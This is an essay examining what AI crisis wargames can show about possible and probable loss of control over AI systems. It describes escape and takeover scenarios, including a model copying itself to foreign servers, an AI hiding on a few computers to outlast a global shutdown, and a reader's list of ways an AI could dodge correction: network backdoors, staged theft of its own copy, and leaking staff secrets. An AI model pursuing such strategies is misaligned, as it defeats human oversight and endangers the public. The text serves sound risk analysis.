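# Possibility and Likelihood Claims Drawn from AI Crisis Games

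## AI crisis games and the kinds of claim made from them

An AI crisis game is a tabletop exercise or wargame in which people play governments, companies or AI systems during an imagined AI crisis. Universities, think tanks and nonprofit groups have run such games since about 2017, with officials, company researchers and journalists among the players. People now cite the results in policy reports, news articles and debates about how dangerous advanced AI is. A game that ends with an AI system outside human control can be used to argue that this could happen or that it probably will, but the second claim needs much more evidence.

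Wargames began as military training. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces them to Prussia in the late 18th century. In the early games, two teams competed over a territory laid out on a board. In a tabletop exercise, people sit around a table for a few hours and work through a scenario. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places this format midway between a "decision game", in which players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and a full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

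Each player takes a role, such as the US president or the head of an AI company, and pursues that role's goals by negotiating with the others and committing to actions. The adjudicator, often called the facilitator, decides the results of those actions, such as whether espionage works or whether a new model behaves as its makers hoped. Large wargames may give this job to a separate group, the "white cell". In small games one person often does it alone, and that person's beliefs shape the story. Avin and colleagues describe a game in which three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and press reports that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what effects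 the players' moves had. One complete playthrough of a game is called a run.

The crisis in these games is often a loss of control, which in plain terms means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed official and scholarly definitions and found no consensus. The definition in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, requires that people have "no clear path to regaining control". The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. The definition in a US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is broader still, covering any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Stix and colleagues sort cases by how severe and how lasting they are, from a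 "deviation" that people can contain fairly easily to a "strict" loss of control that ends in human extinction.

The choice of definition affects counts of how games end. If a model escapes its test environment and engineers delete it an hour later, that run contains a loss of control under the Senate bill's wording but not under the Singapore wording.

### Three families of games

Researchers linked to Cambridge and Oxford developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play states and technology companies racing towards advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, the teams negotiate, choose policies and invest in research while a facilitator works out the results, and a game takes four to five hours. Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events by 2020, most of them loosely structured. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 later games, played between September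 2020 and July 2024.

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that gives dates for events in a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the group's exercise, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting partway through that story. The group reports on its *About Us* page that it has run the exercise over 30 times and that past participants include staff from leading AI companies and the US Congress.

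RAND, a US research organisation, runs the Day After AGI exercises. In the standard format, 10 to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president, and spend two hours recommending a response to a crisis that unfolds over two turns. On its *"Day After" AGI Games* page, RAND refers to "hundreds" of simulations in all, but the published reports on single scenarios cover far fewer. In the series *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report six runs of Two Moonshots, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report ten runs of Viral Uplift with 119 participants.

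### Five claims from one run

In one run of an invented game, four teams play the US government, the Chinese government, and an AI company in each country. The Chinese company is a few weeks behind the American one. In the third round, the American company puts its strongest model in charge of security at its own data centres because its human staff cannot keep up with Chinese hackers. The adjudicator rules that the model has aims its makers never intended, and that it has used its new access to copy itself onto servers abroad. In the last round, both governments order a shutdown, but the adjudicator rules that it fails.

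Somebody who took part, or who read about it afterwards, might write any of these sentences. (The figures are as invented as the game.)

| Kind of claim | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| The path is conceivable | "An AI company could lose control of a model by putting it in charge of the company's own security." |
| The path is feasible given what is known | "Nothing known about current models, data centres or companies rules out such an escape." |
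| Conditional claim | "If two rival companies are weeks apart and the leader's model has hidden aims, the leader will hand over its security and lose control." |
| In-game frequency | "The model escaped in this way in 6 of 20 runs." |
| Likelihood claim | "An AI company will probably lose control of a model in this way within ten years." |

The sentences about what is conceivable and what is feasible are both possibility claims, which state that a path could occur but not how probable it is. The run is nearly all the evidence needed to show that the path is conceivable, because a group of people got from the opening situation to the failed shutdown without hitting an obvious contradiction. Such a run, like a good short story, can supply what philosophers of science call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about rather than how it did or will.

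Showing that a scenario is feasible requires evidence from outside the game. The adjudicator ruled that the model copied itself abroad, but a ruling cannot establish that a real model has the skill, or that so much data could leave a real data centre unnoticed. Somebody has to test models for that ability, and somebody who knows how such companies work has to judge whether one would hand over its security. Every step in the path needs this kind of check, since one impossible step makes the whole path impossible. The findings also go out of date, because a step that one year's models cannot perform may be possible for the next year's.

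A conditional claim is about what would happen if the game's starting assumptions held, not just what could happen. One run shows only one way events could unfold from those assumptions. Another American team might have kept its human guards and accepted the break-ins. Supporting the claim would take more runs from the same start, with different players and adjudicators, and evidence that real companies under pressure behave as the players did. The list of assumptions also has to be complete. In the imagined run, it includes the adjudicator's ruling that the model had hidden aims, which a summary of the game might easily leave out.

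*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, makes an openly conditional claim. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal and says plainly that it does not expect it to happen, but presents the deal's effects in the story as predictions. A reader can therefore accept that the deal would have those effects and still think the deal itself is unrealistic.

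In-game frequency is how often an event occurs in a set of runs. Establishing it requires a full record, including any runs that the organisers abandoned or never wrote up, and a definition of the event fixed before counting. It requires no knowledge of the real world, so the five claims do not form a strict hierarchy. If an adjudicator allows an impossible escape in 6 games out of 20, the count of 6 is correct even though the escape path is impossible.

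To get from there to a likelihood claim, somebody has to say how probable the starting assumptions are and how well the game mirrors what would follow from them. Write A for the assumptions and L for a loss of control by this path. Then

P(L) = P(A) × P(L given A) + P(not A) × P(L given not A).

If we generously accept 6 runs in 20 as the right estimate of P(L given A), that probability is 30%. If the assumptions have a 10% chance of coming true, the first term is then 3%. The second term covers every world in which the companies are not weeks apart or the model has no hidden aims, and no run of this game provides evidence about it. The real-world probability could therefore be much lower or higher than the 30% frequency in the game.

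Likelihood claims often use words such as "probably", "usually" and "tends to" instead of numbers. Some of these words can describe either how often something happened across game runs or how likely it is in the world. Axios quotes the developers of Intelligence Rising as writing that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". As a summary of what players did, this loosely describes how often races emerged in the game, but out of context it reads as a claim about actual firms.

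### Premise and outcome

Designers of AI crisis games often write an event into the scenario so that it happens in every run, whatever the players do. The frequency of such a scripted premise is 100% by design, so it is not evidence of how the event might come about or how probable it is. It is therefore worth checking whether players could have avoided loss of control before counting how often a game ended in it.

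In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the loss of control is part of the script. In the first turn, players face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin on robots, vehicles and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, all four groups learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and are spreading through the world's digital systems. Smith and colleagues write that it is unclear how a loss of control might manifest, and justify the scenario by the potential size of the danger. The four runs can only inform us about what officials and analysts want to know, and wish they had ready, after control is lost.

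The AI Futures Project's exercise leaves more of the outcome open. By the group's own account, the AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from the ones people intended. Taiwan is "sometimes" invaded, and a few runs escalate to a third world war. Because these endings vary, an analyst could at least learn something about the game by counting them. But this exercise also has scripted premises. In every run, an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China already has a stolen copy, so the theft's occurrence in 30 games is no evidence of how likely it is. The organisers argue that no AI company's security is likely to become good enough to stop China in the near future, but playing the game cannot test that argument.

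Some events are neither written in advance by the designers nor chosen by the players. In the imagined run above, the adjudicator decided midway that the model had hidden aims. If another adjudicator would have ruled differently, the result varies between runs because adjudicators' opinions differ. A loss of control that emerges in play may result as much from such rulings as from the players' actions.

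### What the designers set out to do

Most people who build these games say they are for exploration or training. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say Intelligence Rising is meant to explore plausible AI futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and they call it primarily a teaching tool. The slides for Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* describe it to players as a "sandbox". Smith and colleagues treat AGI as a "technically credible but uncertain" prospect and use their exercises to find out which judgments, capabilities and plans a government would want in an AGI crisis. The AI Futures Project says its exercise has helped inform its thinking about how AGI "might go". Gruetzemacher and colleagues also borrow a typology of policy games from the wargaming researcher Bartels. Its four types are games that draw out experts' mental models of a problem, games that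 compare conditions, games that look for new options, and games that judge players against a standard, and none of them is for estimating the probability of an outcome.

Still, role-play games were described as predictive from early on. Avin and colleagues, in 2020, defined a role-play game as people enacting a situation realistically "so as to predict a possible future if certain strategies are employed". This definition combines three of the five claims. "Predict" suggests likelihood, "possible" reduces that to possibility, and "if certain strategies are employed" makes the claim conditional. They also credit role-play with a good forecasting record in other fields, and cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict forecast its real outcome better than people who only thought about it. But they also value the method for turning up improbable, high-impact events that ordinary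 forecasting misses. These two aims conflict, because a group looking for rare events will presumably produce them more often than they occur in reality. Finding such events is a good reason to play, but it makes the results a poor basis for estimating probabilities.

*AI 2027* explicitly links its exercises to forecasting. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario and that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They also believe that writing out a whole future can lead people to realise that a possibility is "more or less likely" than they had thought. The forecast also drew on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI.

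## What one playthrough shows about a path to loss of control

A possibility claim is a claim that something exists, in this case at least one way for events to reach a certain end, so a single genuine instance proves it. When Matthew Webb swam the English Channel in 1875, he proved that a person could do it and refuted the general claim that nobody can. Later failures could not change that. His swim did not show how many of those who try will succeed.

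One run of a game gives equally little information about frequency. Let p be the chance that a particular game, with its rules and its usual kind of player, ends in loss of control. A single loss of control could come from a game with p = 0.9, but it could also come from one with p = 0.1, which ends that way one time in ten. The usual statistical convention rejects a value of p only if it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance, so one loss of control rules out only values below 0.05. Even an exact value of p would describe only how often loss of control happens in the game.

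Webb's case also had an advantage over any run of an AI crisis game, because his success depended on real conditions at sea. In a game, a person decides whether the AI's escape succeeds, so a run is an instance of people describing a series of moves and an adjudicator accepting them. It is not an instance of an AI escaping, just as a novel about swimming the Atlantic is not an instance of somebody swimming it.

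### The unplugged servers

The AI researcher David Krueger took part in a run in Washington, D.C., of an exercise based on *AI 2027*. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. In the run, an AI went conspicuously rogue, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. They responded with an international shutdown and unplugged every server. They still lost, because the full lockdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers beyond their reach. After discussing their position at the end, the players largely agreed that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else.

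Someone had to decide each of these steps, but Krueger mostly does not say who, so the middle column below is based partly on how such games normally work.

| Step | Who settled it | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|
| An AI openly goes rogue | The AI's player or the adjudicator | That a real AI would have such aims, or would reveal them so early |
| Governments unplug every server | The players chose it, and the adjudicator presumably let it succeed | That rival governments would agree, and that they could find every server |
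| The lockdown takes a few months | Presumably the adjudicator | How long a real one would take |
| A capable AI survives on a few computers | The AI's player or the adjudicator | That such a model could get out, stay hidden and run on so little hardware |
| The AI wins | The players, in discussion afterwards | How it would win |

Chance can also determine a step on the path. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in another *AI 2027* exercise, where a dice roll at the start set the AI's values. The resulting character was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. A different roll could have given the same players a friendly AI.

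Unlike the earlier steps, the AI's victory in Washington was not played out. "We lost" was a forecast the players made together after the game, and because it included the word "probably", it was a claim about likelihood. They may well have been right, but their agreement is expert opinion, and its weight depends on what they knew and whether they reached their views independently.

If the earlier steps are feasible and the forecast is sound, the run is a counterexample to the common reassurance that people can always pull the plug on AI. More exactly, it counts against the claim that a clear warning followed by a worldwide shutdown is always enough to restore control. The run is consistent with the weaker claims that a shutdown usually works or that it improves the odds. It is also consistent with the claim that a shutdown works if governments finish it within a day, since these players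 took months.

The run also leaves the cause of the defeat unclear. Besides the delay, Krueger points to the players' decision to switch off all the other AIs that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. A faster lockdown might have saved them, or a friendly AI left running might have, and one run cannot show which. Krueger does not treat the run as proof that a single rogue superintelligence would be fatal, and writes that this depends critically on what it is up against.

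In telling this story, Krueger also makes a much stronger claim, that somebody's copy of a superintelligent AI is "basically guaranteed" to go rogue somewhere unless there is a change of course or some catastrophe happens first. Krueger supports this claim with a separate argument about current AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), rather than with the game. Krueger argues that individual agents already go rogue, and that people can still unplug them only because the agents are not yet capable enough to prevent it. Krueger (2026) also discussed rogue agents in a commentary for Fortune.

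The argument gets its force from large numbers. If each of N copies independently has a small chance q of going rogue in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With illustrative values of one in a million for q and ten million running copies, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99.99%. The weak points are the value of q for systems that do not yet exist and the assumption that copies fail independently. Copies of one model share their training, so they may tend to fail together or not at all, which would lower the chance of at least one failure. Neither point depends on what happened in Washington, so the argument would be just as strong if the players had won. The argument also covers only whether an AI would go rogue, not whether it could then survive a worldwide shutdown.

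### Whether imagining a path shows that it is possible

No real AI escaped in the run, so the case for possibility rests on a group of informed people being able to imagine the whole sequence. Many philosophers since Hume have treated imagination as the main guide to what is possible. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of the philosopher Stephen Yablo's criterion, which says that a person is justified in judging something possible if they can imagine a world that they take to be one where it is true. The Washington players seem to meet this standard. Together, and with chances to object, they imagined a world in which governments unplug the servers and an AI survives.

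Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher, objects that people cannot describe far-fetched scenarios in the detail that matters. The paper replies that the same objection would undermine nearly all ordinary claims about what is possible. In an AI crisis game, the objection is stronger against some steps than others. People have seen governments act slowly, so a lockdown that drags on for months is easy to describe in detail. The AI's hiding place is harder to describe. The players had unplugged all the servers, so the AI must have been on machines that they had missed or had not counted as servers. A few disks can hold a copy of a large model, but running it at a useful speed may take far more equipment. Whether "a few computers" could do more than store a superintelligence depends on how much computing power it needs to run, which players cannot find out by talking.

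David Chalmers distinguishes what seems conceivable at first from what would remain conceivable after ideal reflection. A scenario meets the second standard only if someone could keep adding details without ever reaching a contradiction. A few hours of play can establish only the first kind of conceivability. Chalmers also describes a mistake that players of these games are especially likely to make. People may think they have imagined that a true mathematical statement is false when they have only imagined experts announcing that it is false. Similarly, when an adjudicator announces that the AI has escaped the data centre, players may imagine someone reporting the escape without imagining the escape itself, in which a very large file has to cross a monitored network.

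Even flawless imagination would not be enough for planning. Chalmers connects conceivability to metaphysical possibility, which covers any way a world could have been, including worlds with different laws of nature. An object travelling faster than a billion metres per second is conceivable, and may be possible in this sense, though the actual laws of physics forbid it. Chalmers considers it very implausible that conceiving of something guarantees that it is physically possible. A government preparing for an AI crisis needs to know what can happen with the computers, companies and states that exist now or soon will, which is narrower still than what is physically possible.

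### Paths shown to be possible and paths nobody has ruled out

William Dray, a philosopher of history, described how-possibly explanations in the 1950s as replies to someone who sees a reason why an event could not have happened. A good reply only has to show that this reason does not rule the event out.

Philosophers of science later applied the idea to models. One of their favourite examples is economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which households that only mildly prefer neighbours like themselves still end up in sharply separated districts. The model removes a reason to think segregation requires strong prejudice, but finding out why a particular city is segregated means studying that city.

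The Washington run challenges the belief that whoever controls the electricity controls the AI, because copies could survive elsewhere between the order to shut down and the completed shutdown. How much readers learn from this depends on what they believed before. A computer security specialist may learn nothing, but someone who had never thought about copies learns of a serious gap in the plan.

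One policy is to call a path possible only if somebody has shown that it is, but this leaves out dangers that nobody has studied yet. Another is to call a path possible unless somebody has shown that it isn't, but this lets in almost any story. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, calls these policies modal inductivism and modal falsificationism and treats the choice between them as a dilemma. To resolve it, Betz proposes, there and again in *What's the worst case?* (2010), distinguishing several types of possibility instead of using one word for all of them. Betz was writing mainly about climate prediction, where scientists often cannot give reliable probabilities.

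The terms in Betz (2016), *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, fit AI crisis games well. A possibility is "verified" when someone has shown that the hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge, which does not mean that it is true. It is "falsified" when someone has shown that the hypothesis is false given what is known. A third category covers hypotheses that people have stated but neither verified nor falsified.

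A single run describes a path to loss of control. It verifies that the path is possible only if the adjudicator's rulings reliably follow what is known, which someone would have to show separately. Betz makes the same point about computer models: assuming that a model of a complex system, such as the climate, can verify possibilities about that system is a substantial assumption. Betz also suggests that simulations in some fields may be more useful as a creative way to think of possibilities than as a strict test of them, and this is a fair description of most AI crisis games.

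Some steps of the Washington run have support from outside the game. Krueger has discussed an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and the company did not notice for days. By Krueger's account, the model gained full control of the machine it was running on and moved on to others. In such a case each command succeeds or fails on a real computer, so the incident is the kind of evidence Webb had from the sea, and it bears on whether a model can break out of a closed environment unnoticed. A hidden copy would also require the model's weights, the files that make up a working copy, to leave the server, and Krueger still regarded it as an open question whether they had.

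The final step has much less support. The players thought the AI might gain power through hacking, by manipulating people, or by "something we'd never even think of". Researchers can test models for the ability to hack and manipulate people. The third route has no stated mechanism, so nobody can test it, and it remains a possibility that is neither verified nor falsified.

The players' failure to describe how the AI would win does not prove that it couldn't. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to name the winning moves, and the same may hold for people facing a superintelligence. But this comparison does not verify that the AI could win. The beginner is confident because grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners at a game with fixed rules, and no such record exists for a superintelligence with a few computers against governments that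 are looking for it.

Consistency with what is known may also be too weak a test of possibility. Joel Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, criticises the standard view that something is possible if nobody recognises that existing knowledge rules it out. On that view, the less people know, the more is possible. Katzav imagines a six-year-old who knows too little to rule out that a neighbour of the same age hacked an offline Minecraft world overnight while the computer was off, even though nothing could have brought this about.

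Katzav's own test requires that nobody knows the claim to be false and that the claim is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures how things work in that area. For a claim to pass, somebody has to show that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could produce the outcome. Katzav's example is the idea that carbon dioxide emissions will delay the next ice age. Very simple models predicted the delay, but this did not establish it as a possibility to take seriously. Scientists accepted it as one when more detailed models, which crudely represent the main parts of the climate system, also produced the delay.

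Betz requires a prediction to be consistent with everything known. Katzav rejects this as too demanding, because no study can check a prediction against all the relevant evidence. Katzav's test looks more practical for AI crisis games. An engineer can work out whether a model of a given size could leave a given data centre without setting off an alarm, but nobody can compare an escape story with all that is known about computing and politics.

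Repeating a story does not help it pass. In the version of possibility theory that Katzav uses, every claim has a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and the degree for "A or B" is the larger of the two:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

Degrees of possibility do not add up the way probabilities of separate events do. If one climate model has established that an outcome is fully possible, its degree of possibility is already 1, the maximum, and agreement from twenty more models cannot raise it. Similarly, if ten adjudicators all believe that hidden copies of an AI would survive a shutdown, copies will survive in all ten of their runs. The path to loss of control is then only as well supported as that shared belief.

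### Moves that would not have occurred to the players

Someone has to think of a path before anyone can check it, and Schelling argued that games have a special advantage here. In a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, he wrote that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In a game, an opponent can make one of those moves. Schelling granted that games also hold people's attention and let them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously, but he saw no reason, in principle, why ordinary analysis could not reach the same insights as games do through those benefits.

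The argument depends on how a game divides its players. In a 1964 exchange of papers at RAND, excerpted on the blog A Horse of Peas (2007), Schelling defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. Only then can the two sides misread or surprise each other. An exercise in which a separate person plays the AI fits this definition. RAND's Robot Insurgency does not, because its attack is scripted and nobody plays the AI. Schelling's argument therefore gives little reason to expect surprising AI behaviour from it.

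In one tabletop exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more capable successors because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. The exercise shows that people can coherently imagine an exception to what stories about runaway AI often assume, which is that a misaligned system will improve itself or build something stronger as soon as it can. It also suggests why an AI might hold back, since it would face the same control problem as its makers.

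Online commenters argued both for and against the idea. An AI might build its successor anyway because it expects a rival company's AI to do so, which is how people often justify racing. But a more capable AI might see the danger more clearly than people do, and might be better at coordinating with other AIs. Another commenter pointed out that refusing makes sense only if the AI can't solve the control problem either. If the problem is slightly too hard for people, a slightly smarter AI might solve it and then build a successor it can control. Whether real systems would refuse therefore depends partly on whether they could solve the control problem, which nobody can find out by playing the game.

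The case also shows a limit to Schelling's argument. Someone brought up the exercise in reply to a person who had already reached the same idea by reasoning. An idea that would never occur to one person may occur to another working alone, so people can collect ideas from several minds by publishing an argument for others to criticise as well as by running a game.

In a different run of the *AI 2027* exercise, the American AI stopped helping to build more capable systems until people it trusted took charge of the AI companies, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. A participant later judged that run unrealistic because it had started from an optimistic mix of AI values. The AI's surprising move followed from that premise. Anybody who wants to use a surprise from a game has to check which starting assumption it depends on.

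### Strategies that never come up

An event that occurs in a game gives some support to the claim that it could happen in reality. Its absence does not show that it is impossible or even improbable, because a move that no player thinks of will be missing from every run, however good it is.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, met this problem when he answered a reader's objection. In one of the story's two endings, a company catches its AI, Agent-4, working against it, and a committee cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share. The reader asked why such a capable system would let this happen. It could have planted a backdoor in the company's network to escape even after a shutdown, let a competitor steal a copy of it in what looked like an ordinary theft, or influenced the people involved, for instance by leaking the misdeeds of employees who favoured caution.

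Kokotajlo called the objection the best the team had received so far. He replied in part that none of this had happened in the team's wargames, though he added that the reason might be "lack of imagination on the part of our players". He accepted that the strategies were plausible but doubted that they were low-risk for the AI, and he thought the backdoor and the staged theft were probably riskier than political influence. Agent-4 might also be very good at AI research but much worse at office politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of its decision.

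The caveat about imagination deserves more weight than the record of play. Players could be using a strategy in one game out of ten without the designers having seen it in the 25 or so runs behind *AI 2027*. If those runs were independent, a strategy absent from all of them could still occur in up to about 11% of games at the conventional 5% level, because 0.887^25 is roughly 0.05.

How much the absence tells us about the world depends on how often players would have tried the strategy if it were a good one. Suppose that a backdoor really would save an AI like Agent-4, but that this is hard for people to see, so players would try it in 5% of runs. Suppose that if it were useless, they would still try it in 1%. The chance of 25 runs without a backdoor is then 28% if the strategy is good and 78% if it is useless. The absence favours "useless" by less than three to one, which is weak evidence.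 If the strategy were so obvious that players would try a good version in half of all runs, 25 runs without it would be nearly conclusive. (All these rates are invented.)

The calculation shows that a move's absence from play can count as evidence, but only if players would readily think of that move. In the 1964 exchange, Schelling compared noticing an option to finding a face hidden in a picture. The person who drew the face cannot stop seeing it, so they can learn how hard it is to find only by showing the picture to somebody else. A game similarly presents a designer's scenario to new people, and if group after group misses an option, the designer learns that it is hard to see.

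Knowing what officials in a game overlooked is useful for understanding governments, since officials in a real crisis may overlook the same things. These oversights are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which by definition would think of things that the person playing it would not. In Washington, moreover, an AI did outlast a shutdown. This is close to the path the reader had proposed for Agent-4, which was missing from the other set of games.

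A game's rules can also prevent a move from appearing. If nobody plays the AI, no run will contain a clever decision by the AI. A plan that needs years of hiding cannot unfold in a game that covers two weeks. In such cases, the count is zero because of the game's design. Before drawing conclusions from a zero count, an analyst would have to ask whether the players could have made the move, whether they thought of it, and, if they decided against it, what reason they gave.

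## How a game's rules and players fix how often it ends badly

A game's design can produce a high count of catastrophes, just as it can produce a count of zero. If half of a game's runs end in catastrophe, that share depends on the starting scenario, the odds on each dice roll, the adjudicator's beliefs about AI and the players' choices. The designers settle much of this before play begins.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

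Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as unstructured role play and got its first full set of rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. It has since developed into five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game, according to the *Intelligence Rising* web page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied all used the online version, though in some the players sat in one room with laptops.

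In a typical game, four teams play the US government, the Chinese government, and a technology company from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. All teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others chose, and they can keep their moves secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, partly by comparing the teams' scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power.

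Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team must make before it can attempt the next. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New AI products have harmful side effects that lower a global stability score unless the players deal with them. In one example, the score falls from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

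Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions every team loses. What happens to humanity usually depends on a safety roll, in which a team that builds radically transformative AI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. Often several teams build it on the final turn, and each rolls separately. If any of their systems is unsafe, the game ends badly for everyone. Even when the teams have signed and kept a treaty to go slowly, a roll typically still decides the ending.

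Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that everybody should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to a roll of the dice. That may be right about the world, but the game has dice because its designers chose them to represent uncertainty about AI safety.

### Three chances of disaster instead of one

Invented odds show how much the safety roll can contribute. Say that each team's AI is safe with probability 0.8, that the rolls are independent, and that one unsafe AI spoils the ending. If one team builds the AI, 20% of games end badly. If n teams build it, the share is

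1 − 0.8^n,

which is 36% for two teams and 48.8% for three. No single AI has become more dangerous. There are simply more rolls, and any one of them can end the game badly.

The designers could have written the rule differently. Three companies that train their systems in the same way might all succeed or all fail, in which case one roll should cover all three. Safe AIs might also be able to contain an unsafe one. Krueger thought the AIs that the Washington players switched off might have done this. The table applies four possible rules to three teams, with the same 0.8 chance of safety under each rule.

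| Rule for three teams | Share of games that end badly |
|---|---|
| Separate rolls, and one unsafe AI spoils the ending | 48.8% |
| A single roll covers all three AIs | 20% |
| Separate rolls, and the ending is bad only if at least two AIs are unsafe | 10.4% |
| Separate rolls, and the ending is bad only if all three AIs are unsafe | 0.8% |

A designer can therefore move the share of bad endings from 48.8% to 0.8% without changing the safety of any AI or anything the players do. Each rule stands for a belief about the world. The rule in Intelligence Rising reflects the belief that one misaligned superintelligence would be enough to ruin everything, however many friendly ones opposed it. That belief may be right, but the 43 games can't test it, and playing more wouldn't help, because every game would apply the same rule.

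Players affect the result by determining how many teams reach the last level. Suppose that one team gets there in 30% of games, two in 40% and three in 30%. If the designers set each AI's chance of being safe at 0.8, and one unsafe AI is enough for a bad ending, about 35% of games end badly. With the chance set at 0.95, the same play would produce about 10%. In the real game, players probably also influence the chance of safety, because teams can spend research capacity on safety technologies. However, facilitators varied somewhat in how they decided how safe an advanced system was.

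### Patterns with a rule behind them

Several other patterns in the 43 games also have a rule behind them.

| What happened in play | Rule that helps to produce it |
|---|---|
| In most games, AI companies moved faster than governments could respond | The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
| States tried to build up soft, hard and cyber power | Each kind of power counts towards victory |
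| Full nationalisation of AI companies was less common in the United States than in China | American attempts have to pass extra checks, which stand for resistance in Congress or the courts |
| Agreements to slow down or share AI development often broke down | The facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |

The patterns may still be true. An American president who tried to take over Microsoft would face Congress and the courts, and a facilitator who ignored them would run a worse game. But then the reason to believe that nationalisation is harder in the United States is knowledge of American politics that the designers had before the first game.

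The question about defection is harder to defend as realistic. It prompts every party to consider cheating when cheating is easiest. A real government would have to come up with the plan itself and get its own officials to carry it out in secret. The facilitator does tell players how difficult cheating would be, based on how much effort went into verifying the agreement, so a well-designed treaty has some advantage.

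In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered teams about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players came from backgrounds where people know about these concerns. The rules allowed a delay, so the refusals are evidence about how people behave in this game.

However, the refusals came late in a game with victory conditions. A team that waited would probably have given up its chance of winning, and with few or no turns left, it would not have seen any benefit from its caution. An AI company that postpones a launch by six months still exists afterwards, but it may lose its market to a rival in that time, so real companies could be just as unwilling to wait. Finding out would require studying how companies have acted when a launch looked dangerous.

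### A pace chosen for its effect on players

The designers of Intelligence Rising set AI progress faster than their own median estimate. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had assumed, but did not then intend to persuade anyone that the game's pace was accurate. In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed the sped-up timeline among the game's limitations and said that they pointed it out to players after every game. Their reasons for the fast pace were that it makes the game more dramatic, that role play works best when changes are large and uncertain, and that nobody can realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100.

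A faster pace probably leads to more bad endings. It leaves fewer turns between the first signs of trouble and the last level of the technology tree, so governments have fewer chances to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

By 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues could answer the objection that their game's timeline was unrealistic. To their "chagrin", they write, the sped-up pace had turned out to be more accurate than their own forecasts. This is a good reply because it rests on what AI developers achieved after the designers set the rules. It also makes the game's assumptions as a whole more probable than they seemed in 2019.

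The reply does not support the other settings, because an accurate timeline is compatible with any odds on the safety roll and any of the four rules in the table above. The timeline's accuracy also does not show that the designers were good at choosing realistic rules. They had chosen the pace for its effect on players and were surprised when it proved accurate.

### Who ran the games and who played them

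Three people facilitated the 43 games, sometimes together. Shahar Avin ran 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. All three had helped design the game, and they also co-wrote the study.

They acknowledge that designers who also facilitate push the story in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally. They found new facilitators through their own professional networks, which limited the variety of views. They also regularly exchanged lessons from their games, so their reflections are not independent. On questions that the facilitator decides, such as whether a hacked company would notice the theft, the 43 games are closer to three related opinions than to 43 separate observations.

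The study was not set up to count endings. The facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events after each game, but the three facilitators did so for only 17 of the 43 games (40%). They also wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. To prepare the study, a fourth author who had not facilitated any games, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator the notes on their own games. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions about lessons, recurring storylines and changes of mind, and the group sorted the answers together. This is a reasonable way to collect experience, but anyone who wanted the share of games that ended badly would have to rely on memory for many of them, and people may remember disasters better than quiet endings.

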